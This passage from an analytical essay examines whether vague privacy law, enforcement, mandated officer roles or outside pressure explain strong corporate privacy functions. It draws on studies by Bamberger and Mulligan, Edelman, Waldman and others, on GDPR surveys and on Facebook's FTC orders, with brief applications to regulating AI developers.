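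On this account, ambiguity depends on both the statute's wording and who answers questions about it. French officers who could get a ruling from CNIL had less need of an in-house expert, as did their bosses. A short, vague statute might therefore produce the French pattern if the regulator answered every query, and a long statute might produce the German pattern if the regulator only gave advice. A lawmaker who copied the vague wording but set up a very helpful regulator could end up with weaker internal teams than expected.

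The German officers were confident that they complied with the law, whereas Spanish and French officers often said that full compliance was impossible. This doesn't fit the usual idea that detailed rules give companies certainty. One Spanish company measured its compliance on a "thermometer", which stood at 82%, and accepted the remaining 18% as risk. An interviewee said that companies with ten million customers, such as banks and telecoms providers, set money aside for fines as if they were a tax. A French officer with experience in all the countries thought that the Germans took compliance to mean having a sound process, while the others took it to mean satisfying every formal requirement.

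The economic model in the previous section suggests that a company has little to gain from taking more care if it expects to be fined anyway. The Spanish rules may have weakened privacy work because nobody could satisfy all of them, and a shorter set of exact rules might not have had that effect. If so, the Spanish interviews are better evidence against rules that companies cannot meet than against detailed rules in general.

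Bamberger and Mulligan named regulatory ambiguity as one of several causes, in a discussion of what they call early hypotheses. They also credited publicity about breaches and fines, active regulators, and pressure from groups with an interest in privacy. In the United States these groups were mainly privacy and consumer advocates, and in Germany they were works councils, the employee bodies that have a say in how companies use data about their staff. To support the point about ambiguity, Bamberger and Mulligan cite a collection edited by Edelman and Mark Suchman, which suggests that unclear law and uneven enforcement can make organisations pay more attention to law. This is a weaker claim than that unclear law makes them build powerful teams.

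### How far leaders can represent other companies

Bamberger and Mulligan write that they did not choose their interviewees to produce findings about firms in general. This matters to legislators because their laws also apply to companies that aren't considered leaders. Suppose that under a vague law 10 companies in 100 build excellent privacy teams and 90 do almost nothing, while under a detailed law all 100 have a modest team. Interviews with leaders would make the vague law look better, even though 90 of the companies would have stronger teams under the detailed one. The German officer's guess about how many companies ignored the duty to appoint someone is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

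The limitation may matter less for frontier AI developers, which are few, large and closely watched, and so resemble the leading companies more than the average one. But a law on severe AI risks also has to work on the least careful developer, and the interviews contain little about how reluctant companies behave.

The way the officers were chosen may also have influenced the findings about the leaders themselves. Experts who admire prominent, outward-looking privacy officers will tend to name officers of that kind, and could easily overlook a company whose engineers protected data well. Professional associations were also spreading an American model of the job, and German officers said they had based their own roles on it. This might make American and German leaders look more alike than their countries' laws alone would have. But selection can't easily explain the weaker teams in Spain and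 France, because experts had named those officers as leaders too.

Most of the evidence about the officers' power comes from the officers themselves. They may have unintentionally overrated their influence, or described their programme as they designed it rather than as it worked in practice. Organisation charts and training materials can confirm some of what they said, but not whether a product changed because the privacy officer objected.

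The project's funders included Intel, Nokia (through a research grant), foundations and the US National Science Foundation, so some of the money came from an industry with an interest in the outcome. This doesn't show bias, and it isn't clear which answer a technology company would have preferred, since Baker and Raskolnikov found reasons for large firms to want clearer rules.

Bamberger and Mulligan also say that they did not design the research to assess how well any company or country protected privacy. They regard the German and American arrangements as best practice because these match what privacy scholars and organisational theorists recommend. They do not compare rates of data misuse between companies with strong and weak privacy teams. Team size would be a poor substitute for that comparison, because an American company with 300 trained privacy staff may have needed them because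 it collected far more personal data than a French company with one such employee.

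## Was vagueness the cause, or enforcement and compulsory posts?

Bamberger and Mulligan attributed the power of American and German privacy officers partly to unclear law. Seventeen years before their first results, Smith's *Managing Privacy* (1994) had blamed unclear law for weak privacy management. Smith studied companies in industries such as insurance, banking and credit cards, where the general view was that privacy conflicted with running the business. One mid-level manager admitted that when a new use of data raised privacy questions, "we just try something".

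But the data protection board that Smith proposed as a remedy would have had advisory powers, handling complaints and helping companies write their own codes of practice. This arrangement resembles the German system, which Bamberger and Mulligan later classified as ambiguous. The two studies disagree more about ambiguity than about which institutions would help.

### What changed in America after 1994

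American privacy law's general standard, the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, stayed open-ended. As *Accountability as the Basis for Regulating Privacy* (2021) explains, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that harm. This test gives little help to a company wondering whether it may reuse old purchase records.

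However, in 1995 the FTC began applying its general consumer protection authority to information privacy, starting with workshops on the internet. It later checked how websites handled data and brought cases, some against companies that had told customers at least part of what they were doing. A carefully worded disclaimer therefore no longer kept a company safe.

The FTC often settles such cases through a consent order, which binds the company for many years. Microsoft accepted one in 2002 over the security of its Passport login service, and Google accepted one in 2011 over its social network Buzz. Google had to run a comprehensive privacy programme, make particular employees responsible for it, and obtain outside assessments every two years for 20 years. Such an order adds management-based regulation and a role mandate to the vague standard for the company that accepts it. Other companies'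 privacy officers can cite the order when they ask for money or staff.

Breach-notification laws require a company to tell people when it has lost control of their data. California's took effect in 2003, and 45 state legislatures had passed one by the time of the 2013 article. These laws turned lapses that outsiders would never have noticed into news stories, often followed by investigations and settlements. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, they drew the attention of boards, shareholders, insurers and business partners. But a duty to notify customers is a fairly specific rule, so specific rules may have done as much to strengthen American privacy officers as the vague standard did.

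Privacy advocates gained influence too. From 1995, they could confront companies at FTC workshops in front of journalists, congressional staff and the regulator. They could also file complaints asking the FTC to investigate a company, so even a small organisation could frighten a large company with the threat of an investigation.

Privacy work was becoming a profession over the same years. TRUSTe, which certifies websites' privacy practices, started in 1997, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals had more than 12,000 members by 2013. An officer who knows what other companies do can tell executives that their own company is falling behind. But the profession grew partly because companies were hiring more privacy officers, so the membership figures can't show how much of that hiring the profession caused.

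Bamberger and Mulligan also list European rules on international data transfers among the influences on American firms. The EU's 1995 directive restricted transfers to countries without adequate protection, and from 2000 American companies could receive European data by certifying that they met agreed principles. Some American firms also had detailed duties at home, so not all the American officers worked under vague law alone. Since 2003, for example, federal health privacy rules have required most hospitals and health insurers to designate a privacy official.

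Vagueness may still have mattered. The economic model described earlier predicts that an uncertain standard makes an interpreter valuable only when mistakes have serious consequences. Both Smith's companies and the companies of 2010 faced an unclear law. Smith's companies ran little risk of punishment or publicity and did little, while the companies of 2010 ran a much greater risk of both, and the leading ones built strong teams. This is consistent with vagueness and enforcement working together, but equally consistent with enforcement and publicity alone causing the difference. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to see similar American companies under a detailed law that the FTC enforced and publicised just as much.

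The law may not even have stayed equally vague. Bamberger and Mulligan write that the FTC's new enforcement methods made firms less certain about how to comply. But each settlement and staff report added to a public record of what the agency disliked. The law might therefore have been harder to follow in 2010 than in 1994 for a company without a privacy specialist, but easier for a specialist who had read the whole record.

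### Germany's compulsory officers

Germany enacted its federal data protection law in 1977. By the time of the interviews, a company with more than nine employees processing personal data by computer had to appoint a data protection officer within a month of starting. The officer reported directly to the head of the company and had a right to see relevant documents. The company had to fund the officer's training and could not penalise the officer for doing the job. It risked a fine of €50,000 if it appointed nobody, chose somebody unqualified or gave the officer too few resources.

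Regulators were reluctant to impose the largest fines. One officer thought a company without the required post might have to pay about €10,000 after a serious data leak, and added, "who cares?" The law could make a company fill the post, but it had trouble ensuring that the person in it had influence. Some companies complied by hiring an outside contractor, and officers said some firms preferred this because they could cancel a contract more easily than dismiss a protected employee.

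Works councils were allies of the leading privacy officers and had powers of their own. A German company needed its works council's agreement before it could use employees' data to monitor their behaviour or the quality of their work. Workers also had representatives on company boards, and news of a data breach spread quickly through the councils. A manager who ignored the privacy officer could therefore face a second objection from workers' representatives, who were much harder to ignore.

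Officers could also call on the regulator. One described taking reluctant managers to a meeting with the data protection authority so that they would hear the same message from an official, which made the officer's own advice harder to dismiss. Legal independence also allowed an officer who took part in debates over new legislation to criticise a proposal on privacy grounds while the company's business side argued about its cost.

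All these arrangements were in place for years before German officers reached the position that Bamberger and Mulligan admired. In 1999, one scholar still described German data protection as partly bureaucratised. The interviews suggest that the legal duty was enough to create an office with some influence in many companies, though far from all. The rest of the officers' influence came with publicity about breaches and scandals, and Germany added to that pressure in 2009 by introducing a breach-notification duty. A compulsory officer had not been enough by itself, just as a vague standard had not been enough in America.

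### Four countries and too many causes

The table compares the four countries in the 2013 article on each possible cause, as things stood around the time of the interviews. The last column describes only companies whose officers had a reputation as leaders.

| Country | Vagueness | Enforcement | Role mandate | Outside pressure | Privacy functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Broad general standard; detailed rules in some industries | Selected FTC cases, publicity and long consent orders | None in general; some in health care and consent orders | Privacy and consumer advocates, press | Strong |
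| Germany | Statute more detailed than the American standard; regulators gave non-binding advice | Fines light; breaches increasingly public | Independent officer above a size threshold | Works councils, press | Strong |
| Spain | Detailed rules | Public sanctions that companies came to expect | No general duty to appoint a privacy officer | Consumer groups and unions, often seeking fines | Mostly weaker, but growing in high-tech firms |
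| France | Detailed rules and instructions from the regulator | Historically limited; inspections and published sanctions increasing | Optional officer | Little | Mostly weaker, but growing |

Leading American companies built strong privacy functions without a general duty to appoint a privacy officer, so such a duty isn't necessary. Some Spanish companies simply budgeted for fines, which suggests that fines aren't enough to produce strong privacy functions. Spanish companies also regarded the consumer groups' complaints as opportunistic. Such complaints gave a company reason to document its customers' consent, but little reason to let a privacy expert help design its products.

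The case for vagueness depends on how we classify Germany. If vagueness means that companies do most of the interpreting, Germany belongs with the United States, and the two countries with vague regulation are also the two with strong functions. If it means open-ended wording in the statute, Germany is closer to Spain and France, and a country with fairly detailed law has some of the strongest functions in the study. Bamberger and Mulligan looked for features shared by the German and US systems to explain why their leading companies were alike. That is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but the same four countries can't also be used to test it.

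Outside pressure fits the results as well as vagueness does. Both countries with strong functions had organised groups that wanted companies to change how they handled data and had some means of influencing them. France had no consistent pressure of this kind, and Spanish groups mostly wanted something else. An open-ended law may give such groups room to argue about what companies owe the public, in which case vagueness and outside pressure would be parts of one cause. But the groups might have been just as effective under a detailed law, which they could accuse companies of breaking.

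More interviews in the same four countries would not solve this. If each of the four causes were either present or absent, they could combine in 16 ways, and the table contains only four cases. The countries also differ in ways the table leaves out, such as their traditions of self-regulation and the age of their privacy institutions.

Bamberger and Mulligan themselves doubted that firms would pursue aims that conflict with their profits without a strong civil society or a plausible risk of litigation. A lawmaker who reads only the publisher's blunter summary of their book is likely to miss that condition. A vague law in a country where nobody sues, inspects or complains would produce a situation like the one Smith found in 1994.

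### The GDPR as a later test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 directive in May 2018, is not a good test of the claim about vagueness, because it changed enforcement and the rules on compulsory posts at the same time as the wording.

The GDPR made data protection officers compulsory for many more organisations. Before it took effect in 2018, many EU countries did not require any company to have one. The GDPR requires one in almost every public body, and in organisations whose core activities involve monitoring people regularly on a large scale or processing large amounts of sensitive data. It also prescribes the officer's position in some detail. The organisation must involve the officer in all data protection issues, provide enough resources, give no instructions about how to do the job, and let the officer report to the highest level of management.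 An organisation that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €10 million or, for a company, 2% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Before the GDPR, the maximum fine in Germany for failing to appoint an officer was €50,000.

It is harder to say whether the law became more or less vague. The GDPR is longer and more detailed than the directive, but it also contains open-ended duties, such as taking "appropriate technical and organisational measures". It also abolished the general duty to register data processing with regulators, which had taken up much of privacy staff's time in France and Spain. For a Spanish company, the law may have become less prescriptive in some respects just as the penalties rose.

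The number of posts has certainly grown. The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) cites IAPP research finding that more than 700,000 organisations in the EU and its closest neighbours had registered an officer by 2023. There seems to be no comparable count from before 2018, so the exact size of the increase is unknown. The figure also overstates the number of officers, because one person can serve several organisations. In the median country the EDPB surveyed, about a third of officers did so.

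### Are the new officers strong?

The EDPB, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, asked 25 of them to investigate whether officers had the resources and independence that the GDPR requires. The regulators contacted nearly 62,000 organisations and officers and received 17,490 completed questionnaires. The percentages below are averages or medians of national results, so a country with ten replies counts as much as one with more than 10,000.

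The share of respondents who said the officer had enough resources to do the job was 38% in one country and 100% in others. In the median country, fewer than half of officers worked full-time in the role. Many officers also handled legal work, compliance or information security.

Officers often lacked the rank and independence the law requires. On average, 17% of respondents said nobody expected the officer to report to top management, and the most common arrangement was to report once or twice a year. In the median country, 14% said the officer received instructions about how to do the job, which the GDPR forbids. Open retaliation seemed rare, as no country reported dismissals or penalties for more than 4.35% of officers.

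High rank could undermine a privacy officer's independence. In seven countries, more than a fifth of respondents said the privacy officer was part of the organisation's highest management. An officer at that level may help decide why and how the organisation uses personal data, and then have to judge those decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2023 that combining these roles can be a conflict of interests.

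Organisations gave more favourable answers than officers did about the officer's influence on decisions. Where organisations filled in the questionnaire, an average of 61% said that they followed the officer's opinions very well, compared with 47% where officers filled it in. Similarly, 55% of organisations but only 40% of officers said that the officer always had enough information. Some of the difference may arise because regulators in different countries chose to question different groups. Still, the gap is a reason to be careful with any survey in which employers describe their own compliance. Organisations supplied 15,108 of the 17,490 replies to this one.

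Public and private organisations have the same legal duties towards their officers, but the EDPB's evidence suggests that private-sector officers get more support. Regulators that questioned only private organisations found that 91% considered the officer's resources sufficient, against 66% for regulators that questioned only public bodies. Private-sector officers were also more likely to have a budget (57% against 27%). One possible reason is enforcement, since regulators in some countries can't fine public authorities. Another is that almost every public body must appoint an officer, including many that would never have done so voluntarily. Public bodies may also have less money, and the private organisations in the sample included banks, which are used to strict regulation. The comparison doesn't show which of these reasons matter, but it does show that support can differ widely even when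 the law's wording is nearly the same.

Enforcement of the officer rules has been modest so far. Ten of the participating regulators had acted on them before the review. The Belgian regulator had issued eight relevant decisions between 2020 and 2023, and the French regulator had ordered 22 municipalities to appoint an officer. The Dutch regulator had considered the officer's position in several fines but had never issued a separate decision on it. The GDPR's maximum fine is therefore a poor guide to what a company with a weak officer should expect to pay.

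About 14% of the replies described an officer whom the organisation had no legal obligation to appoint. The role mandate can't explain these voluntary posts, so they are the most interesting for the claim about vagueness. A fair comparison with compulsory posts would need to match organisations by size and by how they use data, and the questionnaire asked about neither. Germany may offer a better comparison, because in 2019 it raised the threshold at which its national law requires an officer from 10 employees processing data to 20. If most firms between the two thresholds dropped their officers, the mandate was probably why they had them, whereas firms that kept them must have had some other reason.

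More recent surveys suggest that privacy teams can shrink while the law stays demanding. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit and manage information technology, found that the median privacy team shrank from eight people in 2025 to five in 2026. Half of respondents expected their privacy budget to fall in the next year, and 47% said their team had too few technical staff. Yet 56% of the more than 1,800 professionals surveyed said their board gave privacy adequate priority. The sample may have changed between years, and software may have taken over some of the work. But privacy law did not become much clearer or milder between the two surveys, so neither vagueness nor legal pressure seems to guarantee a stable team size.

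Privacy staff are also taking on other work. *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Jones, Kanthasamy and colleagues, 2024) found that more than 80% of privacy professionals had at least one responsibility beyond privacy. Executives may be assigning this work because they trust privacy staff, which would suggest growing influence, or because giving several jobs to one person saves money. Job titles and headcounts would look the same in either case, so we could tell which had happened only from the officer's record in actual disputes.

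## Do compliance staff change what the company does?

Sociologists studied this question in employment law long before researchers interviewed chief privacy officers. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American employers set up antidiscrimination offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Lauren Edelman, who spent much of her career studying these structures, concluded that many of them changed little about whom employers hired and promoted, but that courts had begun to accept them as evidence of compliance. She called this process legal endogeneity because the law's meaning comes from inside the organisations it is supposed to control.

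Edelman, like Bamberger and Mulligan, holds that unclear law gives influence to the people who interpret it inside the firm. The privacy officers in Bamberger and Mulligan's study said they used that influence to ask what customers would expect. In Edelman's account, personnel managers and lawyers mostly used it to protect the employer from lawsuits.

### How a firm's practices come to define the law

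In *Working Law*, Edelman follows the process from an ambiguous statute to the courts. Waldman (2020) argues in *Privacy Law's False Promise* that privacy law is going through the same stages. The table compares examples from the two fields.

| Stage | Employment discrimination | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| The law leaves room for interpretation | The Civil Rights Act bans discrimination without defining it | The GDPR requires privacy "by design" but says little about what that involves |
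| Professionals interpret it | Personnel staff and lawyers take the aim to be avoiding lawsuits | Privacy staff take "risk" to mean fines and bad publicity for the company |
| Structures appear | Policies, diversity officers, internal hearings | Privacy policies, checklists, impact assessments |
| Managers' aims take over | Staff recast the ban on discrimination as a general case for diversity that is good for business | Staff promote privacy as a way to keep customers sharing data |
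| The firm uses the structures in its defence | Lawyers point to the internal procedure when an employee sues | The company produces its records when a regulator investigates |
| Courts and regulators defer | Judges treat the existence of a procedure as evidence that nobody discriminated | The FTC accepts assessments that rest on the company's own statements |

The same thing could happen at an AI developer that has a duty to take reasonable care not to help with cyberattacks. Its lawyers might decide that the main danger is a lawsuit after an attack, and recommend a cyber risk committee that keeps minutes. The committee would learn to write minutes that look good in court. If judges came to accept the minutes as proof of reasonable care, other developers would copy the committee, and in practice developers could fulfill the duty by holding meetings.

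Compliance is symbolic when a company has a policy but never enforces it, or hires a diversity officer but gives her no power. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Compliance structures are not always symbolic, however. Waldman accepts that an antidiscrimination policy can be a first step towards changing a company, and that many privacy staff fight hard for users.

Waldman blames both vague wording and rules that tell firms to follow a process. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), the US Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some harassment claims. It applies if the employer took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures available. The Court had already said in 1986 that having a grievance procedure was not enough on its own to protect an employer from liability. But an employer's lawyer could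 still see that setting up a procedure was the obvious way to prepare a defence.

The GDPR's impact assessments, a form of management-based regulation, invite a similar response, because a company can complete one without reconsidering its product. Legal endogeneity is therefore an objection to management-based regulation and role mandates as well as to open-ended mandates. It probably applies less to a rule like the 5% ceiling on a cyberattack test, because a company can't meet the ceiling just by setting up a committee.

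### What Edelman measured

Edelman's 1992 article, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, argues that because the Civil Rights Act didn't clearly define discrimination, employers had to work out for themselves what the term meant and how to measure their compliance, according to the *Organizations and Law* page of the podcast Talking About Organizations. To test this, Edelman used a national survey of 346 organisations to model when they created antidiscrimination rules and offices. Organisations with closer ties to government tended to act sooner, which suggests that they were responding to how visible they were as well as to the text of the law.

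The survey is good evidence about how such structures spread. It can't show that they were hollow, because the date an employer opened an office doesn't indicate what the office did. Edelman's argument that they were hollow relies on the inequality that remained decades later, but that inequality has other possible causes, such as differences in schooling, and it might have been worse without the offices.

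In 1999 Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger published a study of grievance procedures, the internal channels through which employees complain of discrimination. Personnel professionals had told employers that such procedures would protect them in court, though the case law at the time gave this advice little support. So many employers adopted the procedures that courts later began to give them weight, which made the advice more accurate than it had been at first.

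The last stage has the most direct evidence. Edelman and four colleagues later analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished between judges who merely mentioned an employer's structures, judges who treated them as relevant, and judges who accepted their existence as sufficient without asking whether they worked. This last kind of deference grew over the period. Court opinions record what judges accepted, but not how many employees gave up before suing.

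Privacy law has no comparable count. Waldman says it is still difficult to assess how far the process has gone there, and his examples of deference are individual cases. The best of them is the first assessment Google had to obtain under its 2011 order. The assessor concluded, in words that closely followed the order, that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks, and cited Google's own answers to questions as support. Waldman read a redacted version, which may have left out other checks the assessor made.

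He also interviewed people who do compliance work. Eleven of thirteen agreed with an executive who said "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". The privacy professionals and lawyers he met at two conferences all knew that "risk" in the GDPR means risk to individuals. Even so, a deputy general counsel said that many of the programmes he had seen mostly addressed risks to the organisation, such as fines, lawsuits or having to testify before Congress.

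Waldman concedes that talking about risk to the company helps privacy staff get into senior meetings, since executives pay attention to a possible fine of 4% of global revenue. But the same argument may also narrow what privacy staff are expected to do there, so their rank is an uncertain sign of the privacy function's strength.

### What engineers said about privacy staff

Bamberger and Mulligan had mostly interviewed the people who set privacy policy. For *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) interviewed the people who build the products. Over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, he spoke to nearly 80 technologists and 14 lawyers at private firms. The article draws on 40 of them, and the technologists among those 40 had all worked at high-tech companies.

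Most of the technologists understood privacy much more narrowly than the privacy officers did. Some thought it meant telling users what would happen to their data and letting them choose. Others equated it with security, and nine explicitly identified it with encryption. A company can encrypt data and still use it in ways its customers would object to, so an engineer who equates privacy with encryption would miss many of the problems a privacy officer worries about.

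Engineers rarely had contact with privacy staff. Several had never met a privacy specialist, and eleven people remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined the company. One recalled a five-minute video about sensitive information. A senior engineer said he had made all the privacy decisions himself, though he was sure there was somebody "on paper" he should have asked. Some in-house lawyers said they waited for engineers to come to them. But engineers with no privacy training often couldn't tell when they needed to ask, so a problem could go unnoticed even when everyone was willing to help.

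One possible remedy, favoured by the officers Bamberger and Mulligan studied, is to put privacy experts inside the business units so that privacy becomes a design requirement. Google seemed to do this when it created a privacy team in 2010. But former employees told Waldman that the team concentrated on security and operated like a separate department, clearing products at the end of the design process. One remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".

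On this account, the experts at Google weren't really embedded, so the Google evidence doesn't refute the idea of embedding experts. To tell whether a company has really done so, an outsider would need to know whether its experts attend design meetings and whether designs change afterwards.

Waldman found about a third of his interviewees through other interviewees, approached others at conferences, and doesn't claim that they represent engineers in general. He also can't match them with the officers whom Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed, so some of the contrast may be between companies with good privacy functions and companies with poor ones, rather than between the top and bottom of the same company. Engineers also don't see everything a privacy officer does. If she persuades executives to drop a project before design begins, the engineers who would have built it may never hear about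 her.

*Industry Unbound* (2021), Waldman's book on the same subject, draws on more research. Paul Ohm's review in Jotwell describes 125 interviews over four years and time spent in design meetings and company break rooms. Waldman argues that companies limit their privacy staff in subtle ways. In what he calls the "access trap", staff come to believe they should object only to the worst problems, because executives will stop consulting them if they complain too often. The in-house lawyers in Nelson and Nielsen's research behaved in much the same way.

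When Solove asked in *Ari Waldman Interview* how the GDPR was falling short, Waldman described two companies that had reduced the impact assessment to a small chart on engineers' desks. At one of them, engineers were told to tick "no" in every box, indicating that their work posed no privacy risk. The privacy professionals and lawyers who wrote the form had themselves defeated the assessment's purpose, and they said they had to make things easy for engineers who didn't understand privacy.

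Waldman told Solove that no internal privacy programme could provide real accountability, and that regulators should judge companies by whether their products protect people. Solove, a legal scholar who also runs a privacy training business, thinks such programmes are generally good despite their failings. Neither has decisive evidence by Waldman's own test. Waldman points to products that launched with serious privacy flaws, such as the first version of the game Pokémon Go, which had full access to some players' Google accounts. But he doesn't compare the products of companies with strong and weak privacy teams, so he can't show that the teams made no difference.

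### Companies that had been in trouble

One group of Waldman's interviewees gave a more encouraging account. Many of the designers who said they were committed to privacy worked for companies that had been through strong regulatory intervention. One, recalling when the company was under a consent decree, said, "No one wants to be the one who's responsible for that happening again." Employees of these companies could describe specific ways they built privacy into their designs. Those whose employers had only been fined, or made to hire one or two people, were much less able to do so.

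At other companies, lawyers and executives used weak enforcement as a reason not to act. A former general counsel at a New York technology company told Waldman that the "fairly low risk" of an FTC case was a reason not to push engineers to change a design. This supports the view that privacy staff get much of their influence from enforcement, and it fits the economic model of uncertain standards.

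But Waldman's evidence here is thin. He kept the companies' names secret to protect his sources, and he doesn't say how many employees or companies the comparison covers. He also says that not every order had this effect, and that Google's and Facebook's apparently didn't. In his view, the effective orders demanded more than a "comprehensive privacy program" and had the support of senior managers. That may be right, but a company whose executives already care about privacy would probably respond better to any order.

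### When giving somebody responsibility worked

Stronger evidence that internal structures can change outcomes comes from employment, the field in which Edelman developed her theory. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 private-sector workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They asked each employer when it had introduced various diversity measures, and combined the answers with the yearly reports on staff race and sex that large employers must send the federal government. They could then compare the race and sex of managers at the same workplace before and after it introduced a measure.

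Diversity training and scoring managers on diversity did least to increase the share of white women, black women and black men in management. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. The broadest gains followed when an employer made somebody responsible for results, by writing an affirmative action plan, setting up a diversity committee or appointing diversity staff. After an employer created a committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by about 19%, a black woman by about 27% and a black man by about 12%.

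These are increases in odds, so the shares of management jobs changed less than the percentages might suggest. If white women held 25% of management jobs, a 19% increase in the odds would take them to about 28%. If black women held 2%, a 27% increase would take them to about 2.5%. The gains are real but gradual, and compatible with Edelman's observation that much inequality remained.

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly also found that training, mentoring and the other programmes worked better in workplaces where somebody was responsible. Some programmes also had stronger effects at federal contractors. In those years contractors had to write affirmative action plans, and they typically put a manager in charge of compliance. Vague law can't explain their advantage, because contractors had more specific duties than other employers. The finding seems instead to support combining management-based regulation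 with a responsible person and a government customer that could take its business elsewhere.

An employer may have created a committee because its executives had just become serious about diversity, in which case some of the later gains would have happened without the committee. Comparing each workplace with its own past controls for fixed differences between employers, but it can't fully control for a change in executives' commitment that coincided with the new committee.

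The result may also depend on having outcomes to count. A diversity committee could look at the figures every year and ask a department why it had promoted no women. Privacy staff have no such annual figure, and a safety team trying to prevent a rare disaster has even less to measure. If responsibility works mainly because somebody can check the results, the same structure could be much weaker at an AI developer. The company could give the team measurable intermediate goals, such as the share of known safeguard failures fixed before release, but staff might then try to improve the measure rather than safety.

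### Facebook under two orders

Facebook, now Meta, has operated under two FTC privacy orders with very different terms. The first took effect in 2012, after the FTC accused the company of breaking promises about users' data. Like Google under its 2011 order, Facebook had to run a comprehensive privacy programme and obtain regular outside assessments.

The accounting firm PwC assessed the programme for the two years to February 2017 and judged that its controls were working effectively. During that period, Facebook learned that an outside researcher had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later said that up to 87 million people might be affected. Waldman blames the assessments' reliance on statements from company officers, which he says allowed Facebook to lie routinely to the FTC. He bases this charge on a 2019 government complaint, which Facebook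 settled without admitting the allegations.

The settlement included a $5 billion penalty and a second order, which took effect in 2020. The order required an independent privacy committee on the board and compliance officers whom only that committee could remove. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance personally every quarter. Facebook also had to review the privacy risks of each new or changed product before launch and document the result. The order combined a role mandate with management-based regulation, and the size of the penalty made the threat of further enforcement credible.

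Waldman thought that the second order repeated the main weakness of the first, because it let the assessor work entirely from documents that Facebook supplied. But when the FTC announced the settlement, it said that the assessor had to gather and test evidence independently, and could not rely primarily on management's assertions. Later events fit the FTC's account better. In May 2023 the agency reported that the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and proposed further restrictions, which Meta opposed. These findings show that the assessor's role was more than symbolic, but also that three years under a demanding order had not produced a sound programme.

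After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook also hired four prominent privacy advocates who had fiercely criticised the company. Ohm writes in Jotwell that early evidence suggested they had had little success changing its direction. He cites Frances Haugen, the employee who two years later accused Facebook of putting growth ahead of users' safety. Her disclosures, as he admits, were mostly about other matters, such as misinformation and harm to teenagers, so they are weak evidence of what the advocates achieved on privacy.

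The second order appears to have had a large effect on the resources Meta devoted to privacy. Meta said early in 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019. It then began to replace some of the human reviewers. NPR reported in May 2025, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and other risks. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still review new and complicated ones. In October 2025 it cut jobs in its risk organisation, more than 100 of them according to the *New York Times*, and told staff that automation had reduced the need for manual review.

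A questionnaire that gives an instant answer looks much like the chart on which engineers ticked "no". It could also be an improvement, if every team answers the same questions and the software catches problems that a tired reviewer would miss. To find out, we would need to compare how often the old and new systems sent products back for changes, and how many privacy problems appeared after launch under each.

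The second order guaranteed the board committee and the compliance officers' independence, but it didn't set the number of reviewers, so Meta could shrink the review staff while the protected posts stayed in place.

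## What happened when environmental regulators let firms write their own plans?

Since around 1990, laws in several American states have required factories to study their own use of toxic chemicals and write a plan for reducing it, but have left most of the plan's content to the factory. This duty is like the one in Facebook's second privacy order, which covers personal data. Many American factories must also report each year how many pounds of listed chemicals they release, so researchers can check whether pollution fell, which gives them an advantage over those who study privacy.

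### When a plan suits the problem

Coglianese and Lazer base the choice of regulation on what a regulator can easily find out. If firms use similar equipment that seldom changes, officials can study it once and tell every firm what to install. If officials can easily measure the harm, they can set a limit and let each firm decide how to meet it. Management-based regulation is most useful when firms differ widely or change quickly and the results are hard to measure, so neither approach works. In those cases, firms know much more than the regulator about what could go wrong, and the regulator needs a way to make them use that knowledge.

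The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act clearly meets the first condition. Suppose one plant uses a solvent to clean metal parts and another uses it in furniture varnish. The first might switch to a water-based cleaner, while the second might need a new varnish and new spraying equipment. No single instruction would suit both, so the state requires each plant to trace how toxic chemicals move through its site and make a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways to use less of them.

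The second condition fits less well. Coglianese and Lazer explain that food inspectors can't rely on laboratory tests because meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive, and that no simple test can show that a chemical plant will avoid a rare accident. On toxic chemicals, they mostly point out that there are many ways to prevent pollution. A state could in principle limit the pounds that each plant reports, but a pound of one chemical can do far more damage than a pound of another, and the plants supply the figures themselves.

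Management-based rules can be vague or detailed. The Massachusetts statute gives little detail about what a good plan contains. By contrast, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires firms that handle dangerous chemicals to write operating procedures covering eight subjects, from initial start-up to equipment inspections, and to retrain staff at least every three years. A study of plants under either rule would be about management-based regulation, but only a study of the Massachusetts plants would reveal much about the effects of vague wording.

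Massachusetts also requires a state-authorised planner, who may be the plant's own employee, to certify each plan. This is close to mandating a role, so even here the law combined an open-ended duty with a required expert.

### Why a firm might prefer not to look

Plants in Massachusetts have to write a plan but don't have to follow it. Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to explain when requiring only a plan could be enough. In their example, a firm thinks there is a 10% chance that planning will uncover a change that saves it $1 million, and a 90% chance that it will uncover nothing worth doing. Planning is therefore worth $100,000 to the firm on average. The firm will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that, but not if it costs $150,000. In the second case, the law only has to require planning, because the firm would gladly adopt any saving it found.

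The Massachusetts law relies on this reasoning. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of plants said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans. But a plant that did one cheap project and ignored ten expensive ones could count towards that figure.

The model has four cases, depending on whether the firm expects to gain from planning and whether it gains from acting on what it finds.

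| Does planning pay for the firm? | Does acting on the plan pay for the firm? | What the law has to enforce |
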